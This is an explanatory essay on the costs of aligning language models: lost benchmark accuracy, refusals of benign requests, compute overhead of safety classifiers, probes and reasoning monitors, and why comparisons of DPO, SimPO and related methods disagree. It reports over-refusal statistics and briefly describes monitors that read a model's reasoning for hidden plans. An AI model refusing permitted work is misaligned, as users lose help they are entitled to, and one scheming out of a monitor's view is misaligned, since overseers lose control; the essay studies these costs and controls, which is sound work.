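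Suppose alignment lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, every attempt at every question has the same 60% chance of success, and a program can check the answers. Two attempts then include a correct answer 84% of the time. If the model makes a second attempt only when the first fails, it writes 1.4 answers on average. The developer can therefore more than make up the lost accuracy for a tax of 40%, plus the compute for the checks.

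Without such a program, a judge has to pick the better answer. Both attempts are right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the judge guesses when only one is right, accuracy stays at 60%. To bring accuracy back to 80%, the judge has to choose correctly in 92% of those cases. Such a judge may be impossible to find at any price for tasks where people struggle to tell good answers from bad ones.

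Extra attempts also don't help on questions the model fails every time. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers meant the same thing on 40% of the questions, or 79% by a looser measure of similarity. For one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of such questions was 1.0% before alignment and 28.5% after. Liu was studying how to detect a model's uncertainty, but this repetition also prevents extra samples from correcting a wrong answer. The problem depends on the training recipe, and a model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe repeated itself on only 0.5% of questions.

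The conversion can also give a large negative tax. According to Leike, people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The smaller model needs less than 1% of the compute per token. For these users, alignment saved far more compute than it could have taken to offset any regression on a translation test.

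### How much ability do models lose?

Early evidence, from InstructGPT and from the work by Bai and colleagues that Canale cites, suggested that mainly small models lost ability and that mixing pretraining text into the training could mostly fix this. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a pronounced loss in a 3-billion-parameter model, which fits that pattern. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off of the remedies they compared. This takes almost no compute beyond testing a few weightings, but weighting the average more toward the pre-RLHF model also loses some of the alignment.

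Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have made the problem look more serious. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used SFT to train it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Every DirectRefusal example has the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the answer. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

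| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse on all three tests than it had been before it learned to reason. It may have taught the model to think briefly about everything. Training with DirectRefusal took 10 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 15 for SafeChain, but it reduced the model's ability far more.

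The tax also varied between models. On GPQA, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point with SafeChain, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These losses are probably close to a worst case. The safety training included no mathematics or science examples to preserve the model's reasoning, although a similar precaution had worked for InstructGPT. AIME24 also makes up a third of each average but has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point drop there amounts to three problems.

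Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. That finding is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal result, unless the problem there was that every example contained the same reasoning.

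An average can also hide which abilities a model lost. Yuan (*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO eight times, with different random seeds, and compared the results with the model before DPO. About 70% of the preference pairs favoured long, detailed answers about company filings over versions with the figures and dates removed. Training also included an SFT term that kept the preferred answers likely. Each of the three test tasks had 160 questions.

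| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a call to a software tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The average loss of 11 points does not represent any of the three tasks well. Yuan suggests that the loss was largest on sorting because a one-label answer is so unlike the long answers that DPO rewarded, but three tasks are too few to establish that. Individual runs lost between 17 and 45 points on sorting, so a study with a single run could have reported a loss anywhere in that range.

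Yuan decided in advance to call an ability preserved only if the confidence intervals for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can mean the test was too small to detect a loss. Extraction met the standard, and tool calls narrowly missed it.

Scoring also made a large difference. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62%, but it was 99% when the scorer accepted "Item 1" in place of "1". On the sorting task, the model sometimes invented categories, which software could prevent with almost no extra compute by restricting it to the five valid labels. But only 10.6% of the final answers had this problem, so the restriction could recover at most about a third of the loss. In most of the remaining errors, the model chose a valid but incorrect label.

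Yuan's study gives a good reason to report each ability separately. However, it covers one small model and no safety training, so it doesn't show how large the alignment tax is for a commercial assistant.

### When the model refuses unnecessarily

A model can also fail a task by refusing to do it. Mathematics and science benchmarks rarely measure this, because few of their questions resemble dangerous requests. Sampling more answers won't help if the model refuses consistently.

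Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. Both competitors became more widely used, though he notes that the products differed in other ways. He also thinks a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model.

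A model's refusal rate on benign requests is informative only alongside its refusal rate on requests it should refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins (76.4%) but only 6.6% of the benign sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused the fewest benign sequences, but only because it engaged with nearly everything, including the toxins.

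The rate also depends on whose requests the developer counts. If one request in a thousand is a harmless question about biological sequences, and the model refuses 37.6% of those questions, that adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the refusal rate for all traffic. The developer would hardly notice such a small increase, even though the model would be much less useful to the biologists asking those questions.

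### What do safeguards add to each query?

Developers also add safety checks to the system. Input and output classifiers are separate models, usually smaller than the main one, that screen requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. Probes are far smaller classifiers that take the main model's activations as input, which are the intermediate numbers it already computes.

Many systems save money by checking in two stages. If a first monitor costs $c_1$ per query and passes a share $s$ of the traffic to a second check costing $c_2$, the overhead is

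$$c_1 + s\,c_2$$

Suppose that the first monitor uses 5% as much compute per request as the main model and reads all traffic, and that the second check uses as much compute per request as the main model but reads only 2% of traffic. Together they add $5\% + 2\% \times 100\%$, or 7%, to the compute used. Running the second check on all traffic would add 100%. False alarms from the first monitor use extra compute but don't cause refusals, so the developer can make it quite sensitive. If it sends 10% of traffic to the second check instead, the overhead is 15%. Dangerous requests that the first monitor misses never reach the second check.

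*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which had no such filter, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers calculated this from token counts and API prices, so it isn't a direct measurement of compute. In their sample, the average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so 97% of what the classifiers read was input. The added cost would probably be a smaller percentage for short questions with long answers, because the main model writes the answer while the classifiers only read it.

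An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version that covered chemical weapons increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to keep false alarms below chosen limits, so the refusal rate partly reflects how cautious they wanted to be.

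Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs, starting with their own version of the first generation:

| Design | Compute relative to the first generation | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
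| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The third design shows where a two-stage system uses its compute. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per input as the larger one and processes all traffic, while the larger one processes about 10% of it. The total is $33\% + 10\%$, or 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of its compute. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls from 43% to about 5.5%, matching the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

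Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% overhead for the final system and an 87% drop in refusals. Both figures need careful interpretation. The 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while the earlier 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. The new system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the first-generation design in the table.

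The 87% drop is from 0.38% in the older study to 0.05%. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is only 32%, and the probe design refuses slightly more than the two-stage classifiers do. Much of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from better classifiers, different thresholds or a different way of measuring. The post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

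Probes need little compute because they reuse activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as much.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a similar ratio at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. Monitoring every request with a language model as capable as the main one could double the cost. Their probes performed as well as the monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

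In the two-stage version, the probe decides the clear cases, whether positive or negative, and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash produced fewer errors than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. If checking every case with Flash would add 100% to running costs, this version would add about 8%. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still outperformed Flash alone.

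Training a probe can be more expensive than its tiny running cost suggests. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long texts cost over ten times as much as training their new probe design on short texts. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

OpenAI uses a language model that reasons about a written policy before deciding whether to block content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small classifiers first pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and the reasoning model then reviews it. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, the reasoning model evaluates outputs step by step. In some launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. That is up to 19% of the compute used for everything else, which is the figure to compare with Anthropic's overhead.

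OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that this kind of checking can take a lot of time and compute, and can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels. A developer who pays for those labels may therefore get a monitor that is more accurate and cheaper to run.

### Monitoring reasoning and reasoning about rules

A monitor can also read the main model's written reasoning for signs that the model is planning something its developers wouldn't want. The extra compute depends mainly on the monitor's size and the length of the reasoning. If the main model writes 10,000 tokens and a monitor a tenth of its size reads them all, the monitor adds about 10% in FLOP. It adds less in GPU time, because the monitor mostly reads, and models read tokens faster than they write them. A monitor as large as the main model would about double the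 FLOP, so developers have a strong reason to use a smaller one or to check only some of the reasoning.

The main model can also do the checking itself by reasoning about its rules before it answers. This needs no second model, but the user has to wait for the extra tokens. Writing 200 tokens about the rules before every 1,000-token answer adds about 20% to the compute used for generation. If the model does this for 5% of queries and writes 600 tokens each time, the average increase is 3%.

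Benchmark scores don't account for the extra text a model may write to reach them. If a model keeps its old score by writing 20% more, the benchmark shows no loss of ability, but the alignment tax by Leike's measure is about 20%.

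## Why do rankings of alignment methods change from study to study?

Published comparisons of alignment methods often contradict each other, even when they use the same benchmarks. For example, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, compared DPO with SimPO, a variant that saves some compute in each training step because it needs no reference model. They trained four models with both methods and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. SimPO won by 3 to 10 percentage points when training started from base models that had only been through SFT, but DPO won by 0.5 to 2.5 points when it started from finished assistants.

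The preference data also changed between the two cases. For the assistants, Pan and colleagues had each model write its own answers, and the two answers in a pair then differed less in length. The researchers suspect that this made SimPO's correction for length less useful. But the starting models differed as well, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Comparisons across papers are even harder to interpret, because the code, the benchmarks and the effort spent on choosing settings change too.

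### One framework, four model sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tried to remove most of these differences by running all methods in one framework, OXRL, with the same code, data pipeline and evaluation. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, and tested the models on 1,319 other problems from the same collection. The results show how well each method teaches a mathematics task, and may be a poor guide to its effect on safety or helpfulness.

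The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. IPO and KTO are variants of DPO, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
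| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Two more reinforcement learning methods bring the total to eight, but all eight ran only at the two smallest sizes. One of them failed almost completely, scoring 5% at 1.5B. Among the five methods that ran at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO came last at 1.5B and first at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and attributes it to model size.

The result at 7B depends on how the scorer extracts the answers. The strict scorer used for the table accepts a number only in the required format, while a more flexible one takes the last number in the text. SimPO ranks first with the strict scorer but fourth with the flexible one, where DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). Li reports both scores and agrees that formatting causes the inversion.

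Formatting also explains the dip at 3B. Before training, that model scored 10.7% with the strict scorer and 62.9% with the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score to about 18% but lowered the flexible one to 44.3%, so the same training looks like a modest gain or a large loss depending on the scorer. Differences between the starting models account for most of what Li credits to scale. DPO's strict score is 69 points higher at 7B than at 3B, but the two models were already 65 points apart before training.

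Li also changed the type of fine-tuning along with model size, training all the parameters of the smaller models but using LoRA at 7B because full fine-tuning didn't fit on the hardware. To check whether this mattered, Li ran three methods at 3B both ways and found little difference. SimPO's score was the same to the hundredth of a point, which is surprising for two different ways of training. The 3B comparison makes LoRA a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out an effect at 7B.

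### Seeds and significance

A random seed determines, among other things, the order of a model's training examples. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. Li found that the component that shuffles the data did not use the seed, so repeated runs of most methods were identical. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times. Anyone who missed the bug would have concluded that the results didn't vary. Li warns that other studies using the same standard component may have the same problem.

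With the bug fixed, DPO scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The order of the five methods at 1.5B didn't change. Li repeated runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B, where SimPO leads DPO by 26 problems out of 1,319. At 3B, two runs of DPO with different seeds were 4 points apart, twice that lead, so SimPO's first place at 7B could easily be luck.

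In a second experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the best variant, ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT, averaged 53.9%. Li concludes that no variant improves on DPO, because the 4.1-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

The test behind this conclusion divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which depends on how much the runs varied. ORPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.60 points and DPO's 2.27, so

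$$t = \frac{53.89 - 49.76}{\sqrt{0.60^2/5 + 2.27^2/5}} \approx 3.9$$

If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear in about 1.3% of such experiments. That is below the usual 5% threshold for significance, but Li made 19 comparisons. If none of the variants differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and so lowers it to 0.26%. At that threshold, the gap between ORPO and DPO is no longer significant.

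The correction is reasonable, but it makes real differences hard to detect with only five runs per method. By my calculation, ORPO would have needed a lead of more than 6 points to pass the corrected test. The corresponding confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are consistent with ORPO being slightly worse than DPO or far better. The interval is too wide to show that the two are equal by Yuan's standard.

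Li claims that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But ORPO's lead of 2.48 standard deviations still failed the significance test. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations requires about 26 runs per method, even without the correction for multiple comparisons.

The number of independent runs is also unclear. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, apparently because of the seed bug. This seems to conflict with Li's table, where every method's accuracy varies between runs.

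ORPO's score was close to the 54.4% that SFT reached in the main comparison, so the SFT part of its objective may explain much of its lead.

The same caution applies to Li's results on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems. Five of the trained models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread smaller than the standard error of a single score on that many problems, which is about 0.6 points. Li describes their order as another inversion, but it could change if the experiment were repeated.

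### Identical settings are not equal tuning

The only significant difference in the second experiment was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. The settings may explain this gap.

Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method in the main comparison and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for all four preference methods. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the total change in an answer's log-probability since training began, while in SimPO it multiplies the average log-probability per token. The same value therefore has quite different effects in the two methods.

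SimPO adjusts the model to increase

$$\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The model reaches the margin when $a_w - a_l = \gamma/\beta$. With Li's values of 0.5 for $\gamma$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, that difference is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Pan and colleagues got the best results with a $\gamma$ of 1.2 and a $\beta$ of 2.5. The difference is then 0.48, and the tokens need to be only 1.6 times as likely.

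This changes which pairs the model learns from. Each pair's weight in training is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers' tokens start out equally likely, and the model learns to make the preferred answer's tokens 2.7 times as likely as the rejected answer's. With Pan and colleagues' values, the pair's weight falls from 0.77 to 0.21, so training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't learned yet. With Li's values, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60.

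Pan and colleagues considered only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO's $\beta$, and 2.5 worked best for all four of their models. Li's value, 0.1, is 20 to 25 times smaller. Li writes that the second experiment used each method's published default settings, but the paper's appendix lists only the SimPO settings above. SimPO also scored almost the same in both experiments (38.2% and 38.7%), so both probably used a $\beta$ of 0.1. If so, the result shows that SimPO does badly with that setting at this size, but it doesn't explain why SimPO did well at 7B, where the listed settings are the same.

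DPO may not have had good settings in Li's experiment either. Pan and colleagues got their best DPO results with $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.05. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got good results from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only with a $\beta$ of 0.01, and some other values made it worse than it was after SFT. None of these models were trained on GSM8K data, so the best value for Li's experiment is unknown.

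Using identical settings for every method removes one source of bias but favours whichever method the settings suit. Suppose that method A reaches 60% at its best learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while method B reaches 65% at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ but only 50% at $10^{-6}$. An experiment that uses $10^{-6}$ for both will put A ahead by 10 points, although B is 5 points better when each method uses its best learning rate. Running more seeds at $10^{-6}$ would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

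Li argues that default settings reflect how people use these methods in practice, and that tuning every variant would have taken too many runs. But the 100 runs of the second experiment took only about 30 GPU-hours. At that rate, trying nine settings for each of the 20 methods would have taken about 54 more GPU-hours, which would cost about \$160 at Li's price of \$3 per GPU-hour. Li also likens the result to a 2018 finding by Lucic and colleagues that most variants of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, were no better than the original. That study searched many settings for each variant, so the parallel is weaker than it looks.

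### How much do the settings matter?

The best evidence comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with plain DPO, varying only the learning rate and $\beta$, and tested the results on eleven benchmarks. One of these was an Elo rating, which summarizes how often a model's answers win against those of other models. A difference of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of

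$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 points apart, so the better one would win 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. If that gain came from the best settings, the model with the worst settings was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it two times out of three. A researcher who compares a new method with badly tuned DPO could therefore report a larger gain than DPO provides over the SFT model, even if the new method is no better than well-tuned DPO.

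Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, so luck contributed something to the 295-point range, but probably not most of it. Chance alone would produce a range that wide across 16 settings only if its standard deviation were more than 80 Elo points.

The best settings also changed with model size and data. The table compares two preference datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback, on the nine settings that all the models shared. The last column measures what a team would lose on UltraFeedback by reusing the settings that worked best on Dolci, from 0 (still the best of the nine) to 1 (the worst).

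| Model size | Best learning rate in millionths, Dolci | Best learning rate in millionths, UltraFeedback | Best $\beta$, Dolci | Best $\beta$, UltraFeedback | Loss from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 14B | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |

For the two largest models, the best settings for each dataset were the worst for the other. Many of the best values were at the edge of the tested range, so better values may lie outside it.

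Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a larger one was just as unreliable. The settings that were best at 1.7B were almost the worst of the nine at 4B, but those that were best at 0.6B did fairly well at 8B. The nine settings also tended to rank in opposite orders on Qwen3 and Llama models, even though both had about 8 billion parameters.

This suggests another explanation for Li's inversion. In the full Dolci experiments, the best learning rate fell from $8 \times 10^{-6}$ at 1.7B to $4 \times 10^{-7}$ at 14B, while Li used $10^{-6}$ at every size. The Dolci values don't apply directly to Li's experiments, because the models, data and batch sizes were different. But a fixed learning rate could suit DPO at one size and SimPO at another. Their ranking would then change with size even if one of them was always better when properly tuned.

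### What does fair tuning cost?

With three values each for the learning rate and $\beta$, tuning DPO takes nine runs. Training all nine to the end costs nine times as much as a single run. A cheaper way is to stop each run after a quarter of the training, compare the results and finish only the best one:

$$9 \times 0.25 + 0.75 = 3$$

Mahadik and colleagues used an average of about 165 GPU-hours per run for the 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, nine full runs would take nearly 1,500 GPU-hours, or about \$4,500 at Li's price, and the shorter search would take about 500, or about \$1,500.

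Early results were usually a good guide to the final ranking. After 30% of training, the correlation between the two was 0.76 to 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 for the largest. At 4B, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. But in one of the UltraFeedback experiments, the correlation on chat benchmarks was only 0.08 after 20% of training, so a team that stopped then would have been choosing almost at random. By 30% it had risen to 0.72. Finishing the best three runs is safer but raises the compute needed from the equivalent of 3 runs to 4.5.

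Each check also needs an evaluation. Evaluation took 29% of the GPU-hours in Mahadik and colleagues' study, although that included two judges and many intermediate checkpoints. Validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts held-out preferences, takes much less compute but was a poor substitute. At 0.6B parameters, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

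Methods with more settings take longer to tune. SimPO has one more setting than DPO, $\gamma$, so trying three values of each setting takes 27 runs for SimPO and 9 for DPO. According to Liao and colleagues, each SimPO run takes about 20% less time than a DPO run. The 27 runs would then take as long as 21.6 DPO runs, or 2.4 times as long as tuning DPO.

Pan and colleagues limited the number of runs by searching in two stages. They first varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at a fixed learning rate, then tried four other learning rates with each of the two best settings. This required 15 runs for DPO and up to 20 for SimPO, and 20 SimPO runs take about as long as 16 DPO runs. SimPO's time advantage therefore disappears unless the team can reuse the settings, and Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that reusing them is risky, at least for DPO.

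New methods can also get more tuning than the baseline. Pre-DPO, proposed by Pan and colleagues, trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and runs DPO with the first result as the reference model. They show that it beats DPO given twice the usual training, so the extra compute in the final run doesn't explain the gain. But they searched for settings in both stages. If the second search was as wide as the first, they used about 30 trial runs to tune Pre-DPO and 15 to tune plain DPO.

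Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 15 runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. So if a researcher picks the run of a new method with the best test score out of 15, and compares that same score with a single run of the baseline, the new method will tend to look better even if it isn't.

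Giving each method the same number of trials favours methods that need more compute per trial. In Li's experiments at 1.5B, one run of SGRPO took 2.8 GPU-hours and one of SFT took 0.23, so a team could try 12 settings of SFT with the compute for one SGRPO run. Giving each method the same compute favours methods that need less per trial, so a paper needs to state which comparison it used.

Some comparisons have used many more runs. Li reports that *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, or about 200 per algorithm, across different tasks, rewards and settings. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* (2024) covers 16 algorithms, also with extensive searches for settings. Li objects that *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* used a single model size, so it can't show whether a ranking changes with scale.

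Combining both approaches would be possible but would take a lot of compute. Testing eight methods at four model sizes, with nine settings and five seeds each, would take 1,440 runs for one dataset. That is six times as many as Li ran, and the larger models would use most of the compute.

### Benchmarks, judges and answer length

Even when methods are well tuned, their ranking applies only to the test used. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ was best for chat benchmarks, while a rate ten times higher was best for tests with fixed answers, such as math and science questions. A researcher who tunes on one kind of benchmark and reports results on the other could make a good method look mediocre.

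The four chat benchmarks mostly agreed on which settings were better, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the model size. For the seven tests with fixed answers, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using several chat benchmarks to choose settings when the aim is better conversation. They add that the other tests were meant to measure different abilities, so their disagreement is partly expected.

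The chat benchmarks might agree because they all use language models as judges. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge from a different company. On overall chat performance, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the smallest model. The high agreement on the larger models makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks decided those results, though this check would not detect a preference that both judges share.

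*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such a preference. Judges rated answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. Across four judges, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style, at about 0.9 with correctness and at about 0.1 with conciseness. Because each judge gave all the scores, its overall impression may have influenced its style score as much as the reverse.

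Their second experiment avoids this problem. They altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Some of the penalty for compression may be fair, because heavily compressed text is harder to use, but a penalty almost five times as large as the one for a factual error is hard to defend. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and newer models may be better at noticing errors.

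A preference for long answers affects comparisons of alignment methods because some methods lengthen answers more than others. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, applying DPO to the Qwen base model after SFT doubled its average answer length. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.9% to 22.2%, a gain of 15.3 points. AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to estimate the result if both answers had been equally long. By that measure, the gain was 6.2 points.

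Length control can also change which method ranks first. On the Qwen assistant, the version of Pre-DPO that started with DPO had a higher raw win rate than the one that started with SimPO, 59.4% to 55.5%, but its answers were about 9% longer. With length control, the SimPO version led 54.6% to 53.3%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model as judge, the DPO version won by 4 points, but Pan and colleagues reported only raw win rates there. Whether the DPO version is better depends on whether users benefit from the extra text, which none of these scores measures.

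## How can methods with different kinds of cost be compared fairly?

Tuning all methods equally makes a ranking by quality more reliable, but a team also needs to know what each method costs. Costs are hard to compare when one method needs human labels, another needs GPU-hours and a third adds compute to every query. Converting everything to dollars puts the methods on one scale, but the totals depend on which expenses the researchers include and which prices they assume.

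### Teachers and data that someone else paid for

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model reads it. The reward for each token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

where the two terms are the log-probabilities that the models assign to that token. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, while a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method in post-training.

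The compute needed for distillation depends on whether the teacher's training is counted and how many students share that teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites a result from the Qwen team, which raised a model's score on AIME24 from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher. If the teacher also took 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, producing one student would take 19,720 GPU-hours in all, more than training the student directly with reinforcement learning. Producing two students would take 21,520, compared with 35,840 for training both directly.

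Teacher models can be a large expense if they are used for only one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that each of the more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra had its own training pipeline. If Nvidia built them only for that model, their whole cost should be counted as part of its cost.

Thinking Machines Lab's experiment shows how much a comparison depends on which costs are counted. It started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. To raise the model's AIME24 score from 60% to 70%, it compared continuing SFT, up to an estimated 2 million prompts, with on-policy distillation.

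| Stage | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 prompts, shared by both methods | $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

Thinking Machines Lab reports that distillation takes about a ninth of the compute that SFT does if the teacher's answers for SFT have already been published, and about a thirtieth if the team has to generate them. A team that starts without the 400,000-prompt model also needs compute for the first stage. By my calculation, distillation's advantage then shrinks to 3.4 times with published answers and 4.4 times with generated ones.

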